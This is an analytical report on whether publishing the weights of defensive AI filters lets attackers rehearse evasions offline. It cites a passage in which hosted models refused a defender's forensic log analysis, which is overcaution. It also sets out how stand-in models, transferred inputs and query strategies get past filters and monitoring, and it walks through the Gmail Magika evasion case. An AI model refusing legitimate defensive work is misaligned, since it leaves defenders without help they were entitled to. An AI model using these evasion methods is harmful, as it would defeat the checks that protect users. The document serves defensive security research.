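# Open-weight and API-only defensive AI models: can attackers rehearse against them?

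## Defensive models, forms of access and the argument about rehearsal

A defensive model is an AI model built to detect, block or repair something harmful, such as a file carrying malware, a message written to hijack a chatbot, or a flaw in a program. Mail services, software companies and businesses that run chatbots place these models between the outside world and the systems they want to protect. Some developers publish their defensive models for anyone to download. Others keep the model on their own servers and let customers send in material for checking.

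An attacker who has a copy of a filter can test harmful inputs on it in private, then send those that get through to every organisation that relies on the same filter. Defenders who have a copy can look for the same weaknesses and fix them. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of free models for screening text, Nolan (2025) reported researchers' reactions in *OpenAI’s new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak*. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, said the release would help attackers as well as defenders and make bypasses easier to develop. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected some short-term pain and stronger defences in the long run.

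### How a filter reaches a verdict

A file filter examines attachments and downloads. Google's Magika, for example, identifies each file's type so that Gmail, Drive and Safe Browsing can send it to the right scanner (*Magika*, 2024). A prompt filter examines text on its way to a language model. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* is designed to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that the model will read. A code reviewer searches software for flaws. OpenAI's Codex Security also proposes repairs.

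Prompt Guard 2 outputs a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the text is malicious. In Meta's own sample, a friendly greeting scores 0.001 and a message telling the model to ignore its previous instructions scores 1.000. The operator picks a threshold *t*, and the filter blocks an input *x* when its score *s(x)* ≥ *t*. In the software that Mozilla.ai documents in *Prompt Guard 2*, text passes when the model rates "benign" as the more likely of two classes, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5.

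A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more honest users. The developer of *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M GEOInjection*, a version retrained for a narrower task, chose 0.9808 to keep false alarms at or below 2% on development data. A prompt that scored 0.97 on that version would be allowed through, but a threshold of 0.5 would block it. An operator can also set different thresholds for different kinds of input. *Magika*, for example, has one for each file type.

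Code reviewers are more complicated than the prompt filter. Codex Security, for example, grades its findings by severity and tests suspected flaws in an isolated environment before reporting them. According to OpenAI's figures in Help Net Security's *OpenAI joins the race in AI-assisted code security* (2026), it scanned more than 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes to a program) in 30 days and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. A team that refuses to merge any change with a critical finding is using the severity grade as its cutoff, while the prompt filter uses a number.

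An evading input is a harmful file, message or piece of code *x* that the defensive model passes as harmless, meaning that *s(x)* < *t*. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the broader term "adversarial example" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, for any input altered so that a model misclassifies it. Much of the research on adversarial examples concerns images, where an attacker can change any pixel slightly. A malicious program must still work after it is altered, and NIST reports that methods developed for images often produce unusable results on network traffic and similar data.

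### Three forms of access

What attackers can do with a defensive model depends on who holds its weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. Anyone may download an open-weight model's weights and run the model on their own machines. A hosted, or API-only, model runs only on its provider's servers, and customers use it over the internet through an application programming interface (API). An installed closed product, such as a commercial antivirus program, runs on the customer's machine, but its vendor keeps its internals secret. A query is one input submitted to a model to see its answer.

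| Form of access | What attackers can see | How often they can try | Who can watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | The weights, and the score for any input | As often as their own computers allow | Nobody |
| Hosted model | The answer to each query, sometimes with a score | As often as the provider permits | The provider |
| Installed closed product | The verdict, plus whatever they can recover by taking the software apart | As often as their own machine allows, unless the maker builds in a limit | Nobody, unless the product reports back to its maker |

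Swissinfo's *Switzerland’s open AI model could help guard the web* reserves "open source" for models whose developers publish training code and information about the training data as well as the weights. An attacker who wants to test inputs needs only the weights. Open code can also come without open weights. *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI published the source of the command-line tool for Codex Security but kept the scanner itself restricted, so downloading the tool does not give anyone a private copy of the scanner.

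The main benefit of hosting, for a provider, is control. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists the controls that hosting makes possible, which are checking who the customers are, monitoring for misuse, enforcing usage rules, patching the model and withdrawing it if it is faulty. The paper is mostly about general-purpose models that people might misuse, but the same controls apply to a filter. They do not cover every way of reaching the filter, however. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems named ATLAS, notes that people can also reach a model indirectly, through a product that contains it. For example, someone who sends a file to their own mailbox queries the mail provider's filter without an API account.

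MITRE and NIST define these degrees of access differently. MITRE counts knowledge of a model's architecture and parameters as "white-box" access. NIST also requires knowledge of the training data, so under its definitions someone who downloads an open-weight model with unpublished training data is a "gray-box" attacker. The difference matters little when testing inputs meant to evade the model.

### Rehearsal, copies and stand-ins

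Rehearsal means testing and improving an attack where the defender cannot see it, before using it for real. The closest entry in MITRE's ATLAS is *Verify Attack*, in which an attacker confirms that an attack works, through an API or on an offline copy, and strikes later at a time of their choosing. This is broader than rehearsal because it includes tests through an API, which run on a machine that the provider controls and can log.

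The best material for rehearsal is an exact copy of the target's model, with the same weights and settings. MITRE's *Full AI Model Access* describes attackers who obtain the complete model and then prepare offline, where their behaviour is hard to detect. However, some of a deployment's settings, such as a key, a threshold or a written policy, may be private, and the operator can replace them. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard classifies text using both its weights and a policy that each customer writes, and the public download does not include that policy.

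Attackers who lack an exact copy of the target can prepare on a stand-in, a similar model that they control. MITRE's *Create Proxy AI Model* lists three ways to get one: training a model on representative data, imitating the target by collecting its answers, or using an existing pretrained model. MITRE's *Train Proxy via Replication* describes how an attacker can imitate a hosted model by querying it many times and training a separate model on its replies. An evading input transfers if it was prepared on one model and also works on another. MITRE's *Black-Box Transfer* describes an input that works on the stand-in as likely to work on the target if the two models are close enough, but does not specify how close they must be.

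### The argument against open release

The argument that developers should not publish the weights of defensive models needs six premises.

1. *The attacker can learn which model the defender runs.* Organisations often announce it. Google published Magika's role in Gmail, and Meta wrote in *LlamaFirewall* (2025) that it uses this open toolkit, which includes Prompt Guard 2, in its own production systems. Corporate technical blogs appear in ATLAS as a place where attackers learn how a target uses machine learning, as CIRCL's *MITRE ATLAS Attack Pattern* records. A small firm that installs a filter and tells nobody gives less away, although an attacker can always start with the most popular one.

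2. *The attacker can get that model, or something close to it.* Publication makes this trivial. It may also expose models that nobody published: according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), malicious actors may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, which are harder to find on the closed models alone because providers control and monitor access.

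3. *Searching the model yields evading inputs at a bearable cost.* Meta did not pretend otherwise about its first prompt filter. The model card in Microsoft's *Prompt Guard 86M* has the warning that the filter "is not immune to adaptive attacks", meaning attacks tailored to the defence. But NIST also states that recent methods can evade classifiers with typically fewer than 1,000 queries and no access to the weights. If that holds for malware and prompt filters, for which NIST gives no separate figure, search is cheap with or without a download.

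4. *The evading inputs also pass the live system.* With an exact copy of a filter that works alone, this follows almost automatically. Real deployments add other scanners, private thresholds and human analysts. Nasr (2025) and nine co-authors therefore examined Gmail's whole malware pipeline, of which Magika is one component. On a stand-in the premise depends on transfer, and NIST cites research that traces transfer to two main factors, the target's own vulnerability and the complexity of the stand-in.

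5. *Deployments are alike enough for one input to work at many.* MITRE describes an attacker who verifies an attack once and then uses it against many devices running copies of the same model. Popular downloads make this plausible, and Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) calls Meta's Llama Guard 3 the most widely downloaded content-safety model. The same article shows how operators can diverge. The developers of SingGuard-NSFA, a newer open filter, attached small extra classifiers to Llama Guard 3 and raised its F1 score, a joint measure of attacks caught and false alarms avoided, by 17.6 points on a multilingual test. Download counts do not reveal how many operators make such changes.

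6. *The defender does not notice and repair in time.* Offline rehearsal gives no warning, so the first sign is the attack itself. A provider can then patch a hosted model for all its customers at once, whereas every operator of an open-weight model has to install the repair separately. ROOST, the non-profit that worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, stressed in ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* that the release "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". For a filter that is less alarming than it sounds. Operators can retrain or adjust their own copies, and the attacker's old download then becomes a stand-in. The trouble comes from operators who never update.

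Suppose that searching for an input that evades a filter costs an attacker *c*, that *n* organisations run roughly the same filter, that the input gets past a share *q* of them, and that each success is worth *v* before the defender fixes the flaw. Rehearsal pays when *n* × *q* × *v* > *c*. Publication lowers *c* and may raise *q*, uniform deployments raise *n*, and slow repair raises *v*. If *v* is large enough, a single target can justify the search, so the argument can hold even if few deployments are similar. In that case, though, the argument has little bearing on the general public.

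Evidence that attackers can evade an open filter counts against publishing it only if the hosted version of that filter would be harder for them to evade.

### The case for open release

Supporters of open release argue that it lets more people look for faults on the defenders' behalf. Casper and colleagues, whose paper is mostly about the risks of open weights, acknowledge that such models allow more open research and testing. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, said in a July 2026 letter that open models "allow vulnerabilities to be discovered and remediated", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Several signatories sell products that benefit from open models, so the letter is better evidence of what industry wants than of how many faults outsiders find. When Mozilla published a scanner that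 tests AI systems for weaknesses, it argued in *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* that keeping its tools private would make its own team marginally stronger and leave the broader internet weaker. However, it included nearly 500 tests based on undisclosed techniques only in the paid edition.

Open-weight defensive models can also help defenders who have little money. Mavroudis told Nolan that OpenAI's classifiers would probably be useful to small enterprises that could not train such a model themselves, and the first Prompt Guard is small enough to run without specialised hardware. A hosted service can also refuse a defender's requests during an incident. In July 2026, autonomous agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that distributes AI models, and its response team wanted AI help with more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. *Who Does Withholding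 Delay* (2026) reports that commercial hosted models refused the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model run on its own machines, which also kept the evidence in-house. Because GLM 5.2 is a general-purpose model and was used for forensic work, the episode is better evidence for making open models available to defenders than for publishing any particular filter.

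Finally, secrecy may fail anyway. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that determined attackers are likely to succeed, and that his group, without looking for one, had come across a method that bypassed the safeguards of all the major developers around 95% of the time. He gave no details, so the figure is hard to weigh. Closed products have a poor record under test. NIST lists an evasion attack on the security firm Cylance's malware detector that worked universally, and another on Proofpoint's email protection that researchers prepared on a stand-in model. Both were demonstrations, and NIST says they led to no attacks in the wild.

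Real attackers seem to use cruder methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers went through 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain. They found 100 evading inputs, which attackers had made with relatively simple tricks instead of systematic optimisation. This may mean that attackers do not need the weights, or that few of them have yet bothered to rehearse. Trager concludes that, since determined attackers will get through, developers should publish tools that stop the less determined. Krueger's worry applies to less determined attackers too, because a skilled person can find an evading input on a public copy and pass it on to people who could never have found it themselves.

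## How searching offline differs from searching on a live system

Password guessing is the most familiar example of this difference. An attacker who guesses online has to use the same login page as everyone else, as SecurityWeek's *Brute-force Attacks* explains, and the site can slow the guesses down or lock the account. An attacker who has stolen the site's file of scrambled passwords can test guesses as fast as their own machines run. In *An Administrator's Guide to Internet Password Research*, Florencio, Herley and van Oorschot find an enormous gap between online and offline attacks, but they also find that offline attacks were possible in only a minority of recently reported breaches. An attacker facing an open-weight filter doesn't need to steal anything, because the publisher gives the equivalent of the password file to anyone who wants it.

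An example with made-up figures can show the size of the gap. Suppose 1,000 organisations use the same mail filter, and an attacker wants to get a harmful attachment past it.

### Succeeding before the defender notices

Let *p* be the chance that a single try gets through, and *d* the chance that the defender notices a failed try and ends the attempt, for example by closing the attacker's account. A try succeeds with probability *p*. It fails and alerts the defender with probability (1 − *p*)*d*. Otherwise it fails unnoticed and the attacker tries again, having lost nothing but time. The result therefore depends only on how likely a success is compared with a noticed failure, and the attacker's chance of succeeding first is

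*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

If one try in a thousand works (*p* = 0.001), a search takes 1,000 tries on average, the same order of magnitude as the query counts that NIST reports for attacks on classifiers in general.

| Chance *d* that the defender notices a failed try | Chance that the attacker succeeds first | Average tries until the search ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9% | 91 |
| 0.001 | 50% | 500 |
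| 0.0001 | 91% | 909 |
| 0 (offline) | 100% | 1,000 |

Monitoring matters only when *d* is large relative to *p*. If one try in 1,000 succeeds, a defender who notices one failed try in 100 stops about ten attackers out of eleven, while a defender who notices one in 10,000 stops about one in eleven. Monitoring stops about half of attackers when *d* roughly equals *p*, so improving the filter, which lowers *p*, also makes the existing monitoring more effective.

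Offline, *d* is zero, so the attacker can keep trying until something works. The chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 0.001, that is 63% after 1,000 tries and 99% after about 4,600. The attacker then sends only the successful message to the live system, where it gets through if the rehearsal used an exact copy of the filter and there are no further checks.

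### What a noticed failure costs

The formula holds only if the attacker has to stop once noticed. An attacker who can open new accounts loses, on average, (1 − *p*)*d* / *p* accounts before succeeding, which is about ten when *d* is 0.01. Unless the defender can link the accounts, monitoring forces the attacker to keep replacing them but doesn't prevent eventual success.

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, write the attacker's bill as

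cost = *Q*(total) × *c*(0) + *Q*(flagged) × *c*(flagged)

where *Q*(total) counts all queries, *Q*(flagged) counts those that the filter marks as bad, *c*(0) is the small cost of any query and *c*(flagged) the extra cost of a marked one. Most earlier research counted every query as equally expensive, as Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, also point out. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, Debenedetti and colleagues guess that a flagged query costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one. Offline, the second term disappears.

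They also tested a commercial detector of adult images that they could reach only through queries. An existing attack needed 225 queries, of which the detector flagged 172. A version designed to avoid flags needed 311 queries, of which the detector flagged 79. If a platform restricted an account after seven violations, as Facebook's rules provided, the attacker would need about 25 accounts for the first attack and 12 for the second. These are estimates, because the detector itself imposed no such penalty. The results do show that an attacker can partly control *d*, because one who can learn from harmless-looking queries gives the defender fewer failures to notice. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) questions whether this is enough, since even a few hundred bad queries are plenty to alert a defender.

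A seven-strike rule also breaks the assumption that *d* is constant, because the first six failures carry no penalty and the seventh stops the account. In the invented example, an attacker whose every failure counts as a strike gets seven tries per account, which together give a 0.7% chance of success. With a hundred accounts, the chance rises to about 50%.

### When tries are not alike

A constant *p* is the other large assumption, and it fails in both directions.

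Some harmful inputs are harder to get through than others. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined repeated attempts to jailbreak language models with 159 harmful prompts. For any one prompt, success rose with the number of attempts as the formula predicts. Averaged over all the prompts, it rose much more slowly, because the easy prompts succeeded early and a few very hard ones remained. The same pattern appears in tests of prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rate as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. A constant *p* of 4.7% would have produced 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. A newer model, Opus 5, is far harder to attack, but its success rate also rises more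 slowly than a constant *p* would predict. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15, where a constant *p* would give 3%.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a formula. They let *p* vary from case to case according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of cases that still resist after *N* tries is then approximately *C* × *N*^(−*α*), where *C* and *α* describe how the difficulty is spread. With *α* = 0.4, a value from their simulations, 40% of the resisting cases still resist after ten times as many tries. Testers can use the formula to estimate the result of 1,000 tries per case from 100, with an average error below two percentage points, compared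 with 12 for the simpler method.

Uneven difficulty hurts the offline attacker more than the live one. Suppose half of all harmful attachments can never get past the invented filter and the other half get past it with *p* = 0.002, so the average is still 0.001. A live attacker facing *d* = 0.01 then succeeds 8% of the time instead of 9%, but an offline attacker with a single attachment succeeds half the time instead of always. An offline attacker with several attachments can switch to another if one fails.

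An attack is certain to succeed given enough tries only if *p*, its chance of success on each try, is also above zero. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a setting where the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, success went from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. Failures alone can never prove that *p* is zero, a point Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) makes about a mail-reading assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts. A run of 6,000 failures would have a chance of about 1 in 400 if *p* were 0.001, but better than even if *p* were 0.0001. These odds apply only to the kind of attackers who tried.

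Attackers also learn from their failures, which raises *p* as the search goes on. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes tests of seven AI agents that browse the web, with 1,024 tasks and up to 64 attempts on each. The original injections worked on 0.49% to 4.00% of the tasks. When the attacker could revise them after each failure, they worked on 30.66% to 95.41%. For Kimi K2, an open-weight model, the success rate started at 0.59%. A constant *p* would have raised it to about 32% after 64 attempts, but it reached 95%. For Anthropic's Sonnet 5, the rate started at 2.05% and would have reached 73% at a constant *p*, but it reached only 31%. Learning outweighed uneven difficulty for Kimi K2, while the reverse was true for Sonnet 5. The constant-*p* formula could therefore give an estimate that is too high or too low for a filter that nobody has measured.

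An attacker who resends the same text succeeds less often than the formula predicts. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), ten different attempts got a small open-weight model to obey an injected instruction at least once 99.6% of the time, compared with 93.6% for ten repeats of one prompt.

### What a query limit does

Suppose the mail filter's provider allows each account 50 queries a day. With *p* at 0.001, the attacker needs 1,000 tries on average, which takes 20 days with one account, but about 92 days are needed for a 99% chance of success. With ten accounts, the 1,000 tries take two days. On a private copy that checks ten attachments a second, they take 100 seconds.

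A daily limit on tries does not by itself change the odds in the table above. An attacker whom nobody is watching will eventually succeed at 50 tries a day as surely as at 50,000. The limit slows the attacker down, which helps only if the provider uses the extra time, such as by reviewing its logs or updating the filter. An update during the search can make some of what the attacker has learned useless.

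The calculation also assumes that each attacker has only one account. Where accounts are free and anonymous, the limit is the number of accounts an attacker is willing to create.

### What identical deployments do

The return on a search depends partly on *q*, the share of organisations whose filters the evading input gets past, and *q* depends on how similar those filters are.

Suppose each of the 1,000 organisations has a filter that misses 2% of harmful attachments. If the filters' errors are independent, an attachment that passes one filter will pass about 20 of the other 999. If the filters are identical, it will pass all 999, so the attacker reaches about 50 times as many organisations with the same work. Mixed cases fall in between. If 600 organisations run the same version and the other 400 run unrelated filters, an attachment that passes the shared version will reach the other 599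 organisations running it and about eight of the 400.

Independence is a generous assumption. An attachment that has already fooled one filter is probably harder than average, so the others are likely to miss it more than 2% of the time. Separately built models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, especially if they are more accurate models. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, did so 99.87% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

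Those studies tested general-purpose models on question sets, and agreement between wrong answers is weak evidence about filters. A filter has only two possible answers, so two filters that are both wrong about an attachment always agree. How much another filter helps depends on whether it fails on the same attachments as the first. A second result from the Colombian study is more direct evidence on this. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. If the errors were independent, we would expect the vote to beat the best model. Buying filters from several vendors may therefore protect less than the 2% calculation suggests.

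Different thresholds can make filters with identical weights disagree, but not about an attachment that scores below all of the thresholds.

### Preparing on a stand-in

If the attacker cannot get an exact copy, they can prepare attachments on a stand-in and submit only those to the live filter. Let *t* now be the chance that a prepared attachment transfers (in the previous section it was the filter's threshold). With *k* independent attachments, the chance that at least one gets through is

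1 − (1 − *t*)^*k*

At *t* = 0.1, the attacker has a 65% chance of at least one success with ten attachments and a 90% chance with 22. The average number of live tries needed falls from 1,000 to ten, which is within the daily limit of 50.

The effect on monitoring is larger still. Each live try now succeeds with probability 0.1 instead of 0.001, so *t* replaces *p* in the earlier formula. With *d* unchanged at 0.01, the attacker's chance of succeeding before the defender steps in rises from 9% to 92%, because the defender has far fewer tries to observe. A hosted filter can therefore lose most of the benefit of its monitoring if a good enough stand-in exists, even if no attacker has its weights.

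Attacks prepared on a stand-in transfer to the real target at widely varying rates. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) found that 3.4% of prepared inputs transferred in a test with photographs, while *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports 44% to 81% for attacks that had beaten the most robust models. Even at 3.4%, the formula with *d* = 0.01 gives the attacker a 78% chance of success.

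Attachments prepared by the same method on the same stand-in are likely to fail for the same reasons, so their chances of success may be far from independent. In the extreme case, either all ten transfer or none do, and the chance that at least one transfers stays at 10% instead of rising to 65%. Inputs that fail to transfer can still serve as starting points for a live search. When Suya and colleagues used them this way on two standard collections of small images, the average number of live queries fell by more than 75% compared with the best attacks that searched on the live model alone.

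### The exposure window

Finding an evading input is worth more the longer it keeps working. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2000), in *Crypto-Gram*, called the period in which a flaw is open to attack the "window of exposure". It lasts until the vendor has fixed the flaw and the users have installed the fix. For a defensive model, counting from the first harmful use of the evading input, the length is

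window = time to notice + time to repair + time for the repair to reach the last user

In the invented example, suppose the defenders take five days to notice that attachments are getting through and two days to retrain the filter. If the filter is hosted, the provider replaces it for everyone at once, so the window is seven days and the 1,000 organisations have 7,000 organisation-days of exposure. If each organisation runs its own copy and they install the update at an even pace over the following 60 days, the window is 67 days. The average organisation is exposed for 37 days, so the total is 37,000 organisation-days, about five times as much.

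Adding the three times together assumes that each stage starts when the previous one ends and that the repair works, and neither is guaranteed. An operator who notices the attack can shorten the window by blocking the sender or the attachment before any retraining is done, while a retrained filter may reopen it by missing a slightly altered attachment. The last of the three times can also be infinite, because some people never install a patch, as Schneier observed. He gave the example of credit card thefts in early 2000 through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, a year and a half after a patch became available. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) found in three case studies that systems stayed vulnerable long after fixes were available. If 50 of the 1,000 organisations never update, the attacker's input works on those 50 for as long as they keep the filter.

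Rehearsal mostly affects how soon the defender notices an attack. When an attacker searches on the live system, each failed try may warn the defender, who can then start work on a repair before any harmful attachment arrives. An offline search gives no such warning, and if all 1,000 organisations use identical filters, the attacker can send them the attachment on the same morning. No repair would then come in time to prevent the damage it can do within hours, whether or not the model is hosted.

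## The Gmail file-type model, attacked through its public copy

The last section used made-up figures for a mail filter. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) measured real figures on Gmail, which at the time relied on a file-type model that anyone could download. They searched the public copy for files it got wrong, sent one through Gmail, and then tried six ways of making the public copy less useful to an attacker. Google adopted the sixth.

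All ten authors did the work at Google or its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and seven had also written Google's paper on the model. This gave them unusual access, including permission to attack Gmail, but also some interest in finding that the repair worked.

### What Magika does in Gmail

Gmail checks attachments in stages because running every malware scanner on every attachment would take too much time and computing power. A fast scan first looks for known signs of malware. If it finds nothing, Gmail uses Magika and other file-type detectors to choose a specialised scanner, such as the one for PDFs or the one for Windows programs.

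Magika identifies a file's type, not whether the file is harmful. An attacker beats it by making it misidentify the type, so that a malicious PDF, for example, goes to the scanner for Windows programs. The attacker then doesn't have to evade the PDF scanner, which would be much harder.

According to Google, the model's weights take up 1 MB and it needs about 6 milliseconds per file on a single processor. It is this fast because it reads at most 1,536 bytes of any file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. Google trained the first version on 24 million files of 113 types, and it reached an average F1 score of 99% on a separate test set. VirusTotal is a service that checks uploaded files for malware, and Google left out any of its samples that an antivirus engine had flagged, because such files are more likely to have a disguised type. The 99% score was therefore measured on files that,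 as far as the antivirus engines could tell, nobody had tried to disguise.

Google published Magika in February 2024 to help other software identify files more accurately. It reported that switching from handwritten rules to Magika let its own services send 11% more files to specialised AI scanners for malicious documents. The developers admitted that they had not designed the model to withstand attacks, and Nasr and colleagues quote them as "looking forward to seeing adversarial examples from the community". Gmail still came to depend on Magika for many important file types because it was more accurate on them.

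### Searching the exact copy

The researchers suspected that Gmail ran the published weights. To check, they sent several files through Gmail, which anyone with two accounts could have done. Gmail treated the files much as the public copy did, which they took as confirmation. The weights were in fact identical when the researchers disclosed the attack to Google.

The main experiment used 1,130 files, ten from each of the 113 types in Magika's test set. The attack changed as few bytes as possible in each file and succeeded if Magika then named the wrong type. Five changed bytes were enough for 90% of the files, and fewer than three were enough for over half of the binary files.

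This experiment did not require the altered files to follow the rules of their formats, so some may no longer have opened. A second experiment allowed only changes that left the file valid. It covered seven common formats: PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, PNG images, JavaScript and ELF, the format of Linux programs. Changing 13 bytes was enough in 90% of cases, and with no limit on the number of bytes, the search succeeded every time. Office files needed the most changes.

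Thirteen bytes is less than 1% of Magika's input, but an attacker has little reason to keep the number small. A person would notice a large change to a photograph, but nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious PDF, and a file with 1,000 altered bytes can be just as harmful as one with 13. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the byte count doesn't fully capture an attacker's effort and use it mainly to compare defences. For an attacker with an exact copy of the model, the 100% success rate matters more than the number of bytes changed.

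The researchers don't report how long the search took, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The attack improved as they tried more altered versions of a file at each step, but gained little beyond about 8,000. If each step sets one byte, 13 bytes take about 100,000 versions. A laptop can process nearly 1,000 files a second with the later release described in Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025), so the search would take under two minutes. Sending the same versions through Gmail at 50 a day, the limit in the last section's example, would take more than five years.

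### One malicious PDF through Gmail

Fooling Magika is only one step towards delivering malware. To test the remaining steps, the researchers got permission from the Gmail team and sent a malicious PDF to a second account they controlled, and Gmail delivered it.

The attack needed an attachment without its usual file ending, because Gmail blocks files ending in .exe and seems to send any file ending in .pdf straight to the PDF scanner, regardless of how Magika classifies it. A file without its ending may not open when the victim clicks on it. The test PDF did open on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, but on other systems the attacker might have to persuade the victim to restore the ending first.

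The test also used only one file, so it doesn't show how often the attack would succeed against Gmail as a whole. The researchers chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, so that the first, fast scan would not stop it. They state that Gmail would normally send a malicious PDF to the right scanner and catch it. However, they don't explicitly say what happened to this PDF without the changes aimed at Magika, so it's hard to know how much of the success came from fooling Magika.

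The public copy let the researchers beat Magika almost at will, but it contained none of Gmail's other rules. They learned about those by trying to send files through the live system and watching what happened. An attacker would have had to do the same, and Google could have seen the attempts.

### Replacing the public model with a private one

The simplest fix is for Gmail to stop using the published weights and train a private model, so that the attacker has to prepare on a substitute model. Nasr and colleagues gave this attacker the published design, the training method, and 20 million files from the same kinds of sources Google had used. The attacker lacked only the private model's weights, its exact training data and any secret settings.

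Training involves chance, so two models trained in the same way end up with different weights. With 10 changed bytes, files prepared on a stand-in trained in the same way as the private model fooled the private model 35% of the time, compared with at least 90% for files prepared on an exact copy. That is still a high rate for a mail filter, since an attacker would need about three attempts on average if the attempts were independent. By the last section's formula, a defender who notices one failed attempt in 100 would stop only about 2% of these attackers.

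An attacker can raise the success rate by training more stand-ins and preparing files that fool all of them at once. As the number of stand-ins grew, the rate approached that of an attack on an exact copy. Magika's small size helps the attacker because each stand-in takes little compute to train.

The researchers then gave the private model a different internal design from the public one. This made a single stand-in less useful to an attacker, but training several stand-ins with varied designs restored some of that usefulness.

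Next they changed which 1,536 bytes the private model takes from each file and kept the positions secret. The attack's success rate fell sharply again, but it rose above 90% when the attacker trained up to 4,096 stand-in models with randomly chosen positions. An attacker who first sent a few test files to the live model to narrow down the secret positions needed less computing.

Training the private model to classify altered files correctly, as well as ordinary ones, had a more obvious drawback. Preparing it for 10 changed bytes cut its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and preparing it for 15 cut it to below 90%. Magika handles hundreds of billions of files a week, so a loss of two points in real traffic would mean billions of additional mistakes. The real number could be quite different, because the test set gives every file type equal weight and real mail does not. The trained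 model resisted attacks up to the size it had trained on, but larger attacks succeeded nearly every time. Attackers could also train their stand-ins on the same attacks, and the researchers did not pursue this repair further.

The fifth repair is to publish a model that is as accurate as the private one but reacts differently to small changes in a file, which makes it a poor stand-in for the private model. This reduced the success of an attacker who had only the published version. But an attacker who used the same procedure to make more versions needed to change considerably fewer bytes to reach a 90% success rate. For Magika, this repair would also have required a new private model, because anyone could have kept the weights from 2024.

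### A secret key in the preprocessing

Google adopted a fix that uses a secret key to scramble a file's 1,536 bytes before the private model processes them. The scrambling comes from AES, a standard encryption method that works on 16-byte blocks over several rounds. Changing one byte also changes others in the same block in a way that depends on the key, so an attacker without the key can't easily predict what the model will receive.

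Full AES encryption would make the model far too sensitive, since a single altered bit would change the whole block. The researchers therefore used one round, which had little effect on accuracy, while additional rounds reduced it significantly. One round adds less than a microsecond per file. The method can be public as long as the key and the private weights stay secret, which follows Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography.

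To test the defence, the researchers simulated an attacker who knows the method but not the key. They trained 512 stand-in models, each with its own key, and prepared files that fooled all of them at once. Even with 50 bytes changed, these files fooled the private model only 20% of the time.

A persistent attacker could still get a file past Magika in five attempts on average, if the attempts were independent. The key helps mainly by making monitoring more useful. Suppose Gmail noticed half of all failed attempts and ended the attack each time. By the last section's formula, an attacker with a 90% success rate would get through before being stopped 95% of the time, but one with a 20% success rate would do so only a third of the time. If Gmail noticed just one failure in 100, the attacker with the 20% success rate would still get through first 96% of the time, so the key would make little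 difference. These figures cover Magika alone, and Gmail's other checks would lower them.

Some of the remaining 20% may have nothing to do with the stand-ins. The keyed model also made mistakes when the researchers changed many bytes at random, which an attacker can do without a copy of any model. Nasr and colleagues suggest that ordinary classification errors may explain some of the successes against the keyed model.

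### What the public copy is still worth

The experiment by Nasr and colleagues supports the claim that stand-ins built from the public design were of little use against the keyed model. Their conclusion is broader. They write that if the private version has a defence like theirs, an attacker with the public version "gains no advantage in crafting successful attacks". To measure that advantage, they would have had to compare this attacker with one who had never seen Magika. The random changes come closest to that comparison, but the researchers present them as a limit of the defence and don't use them to measure what publication adds.

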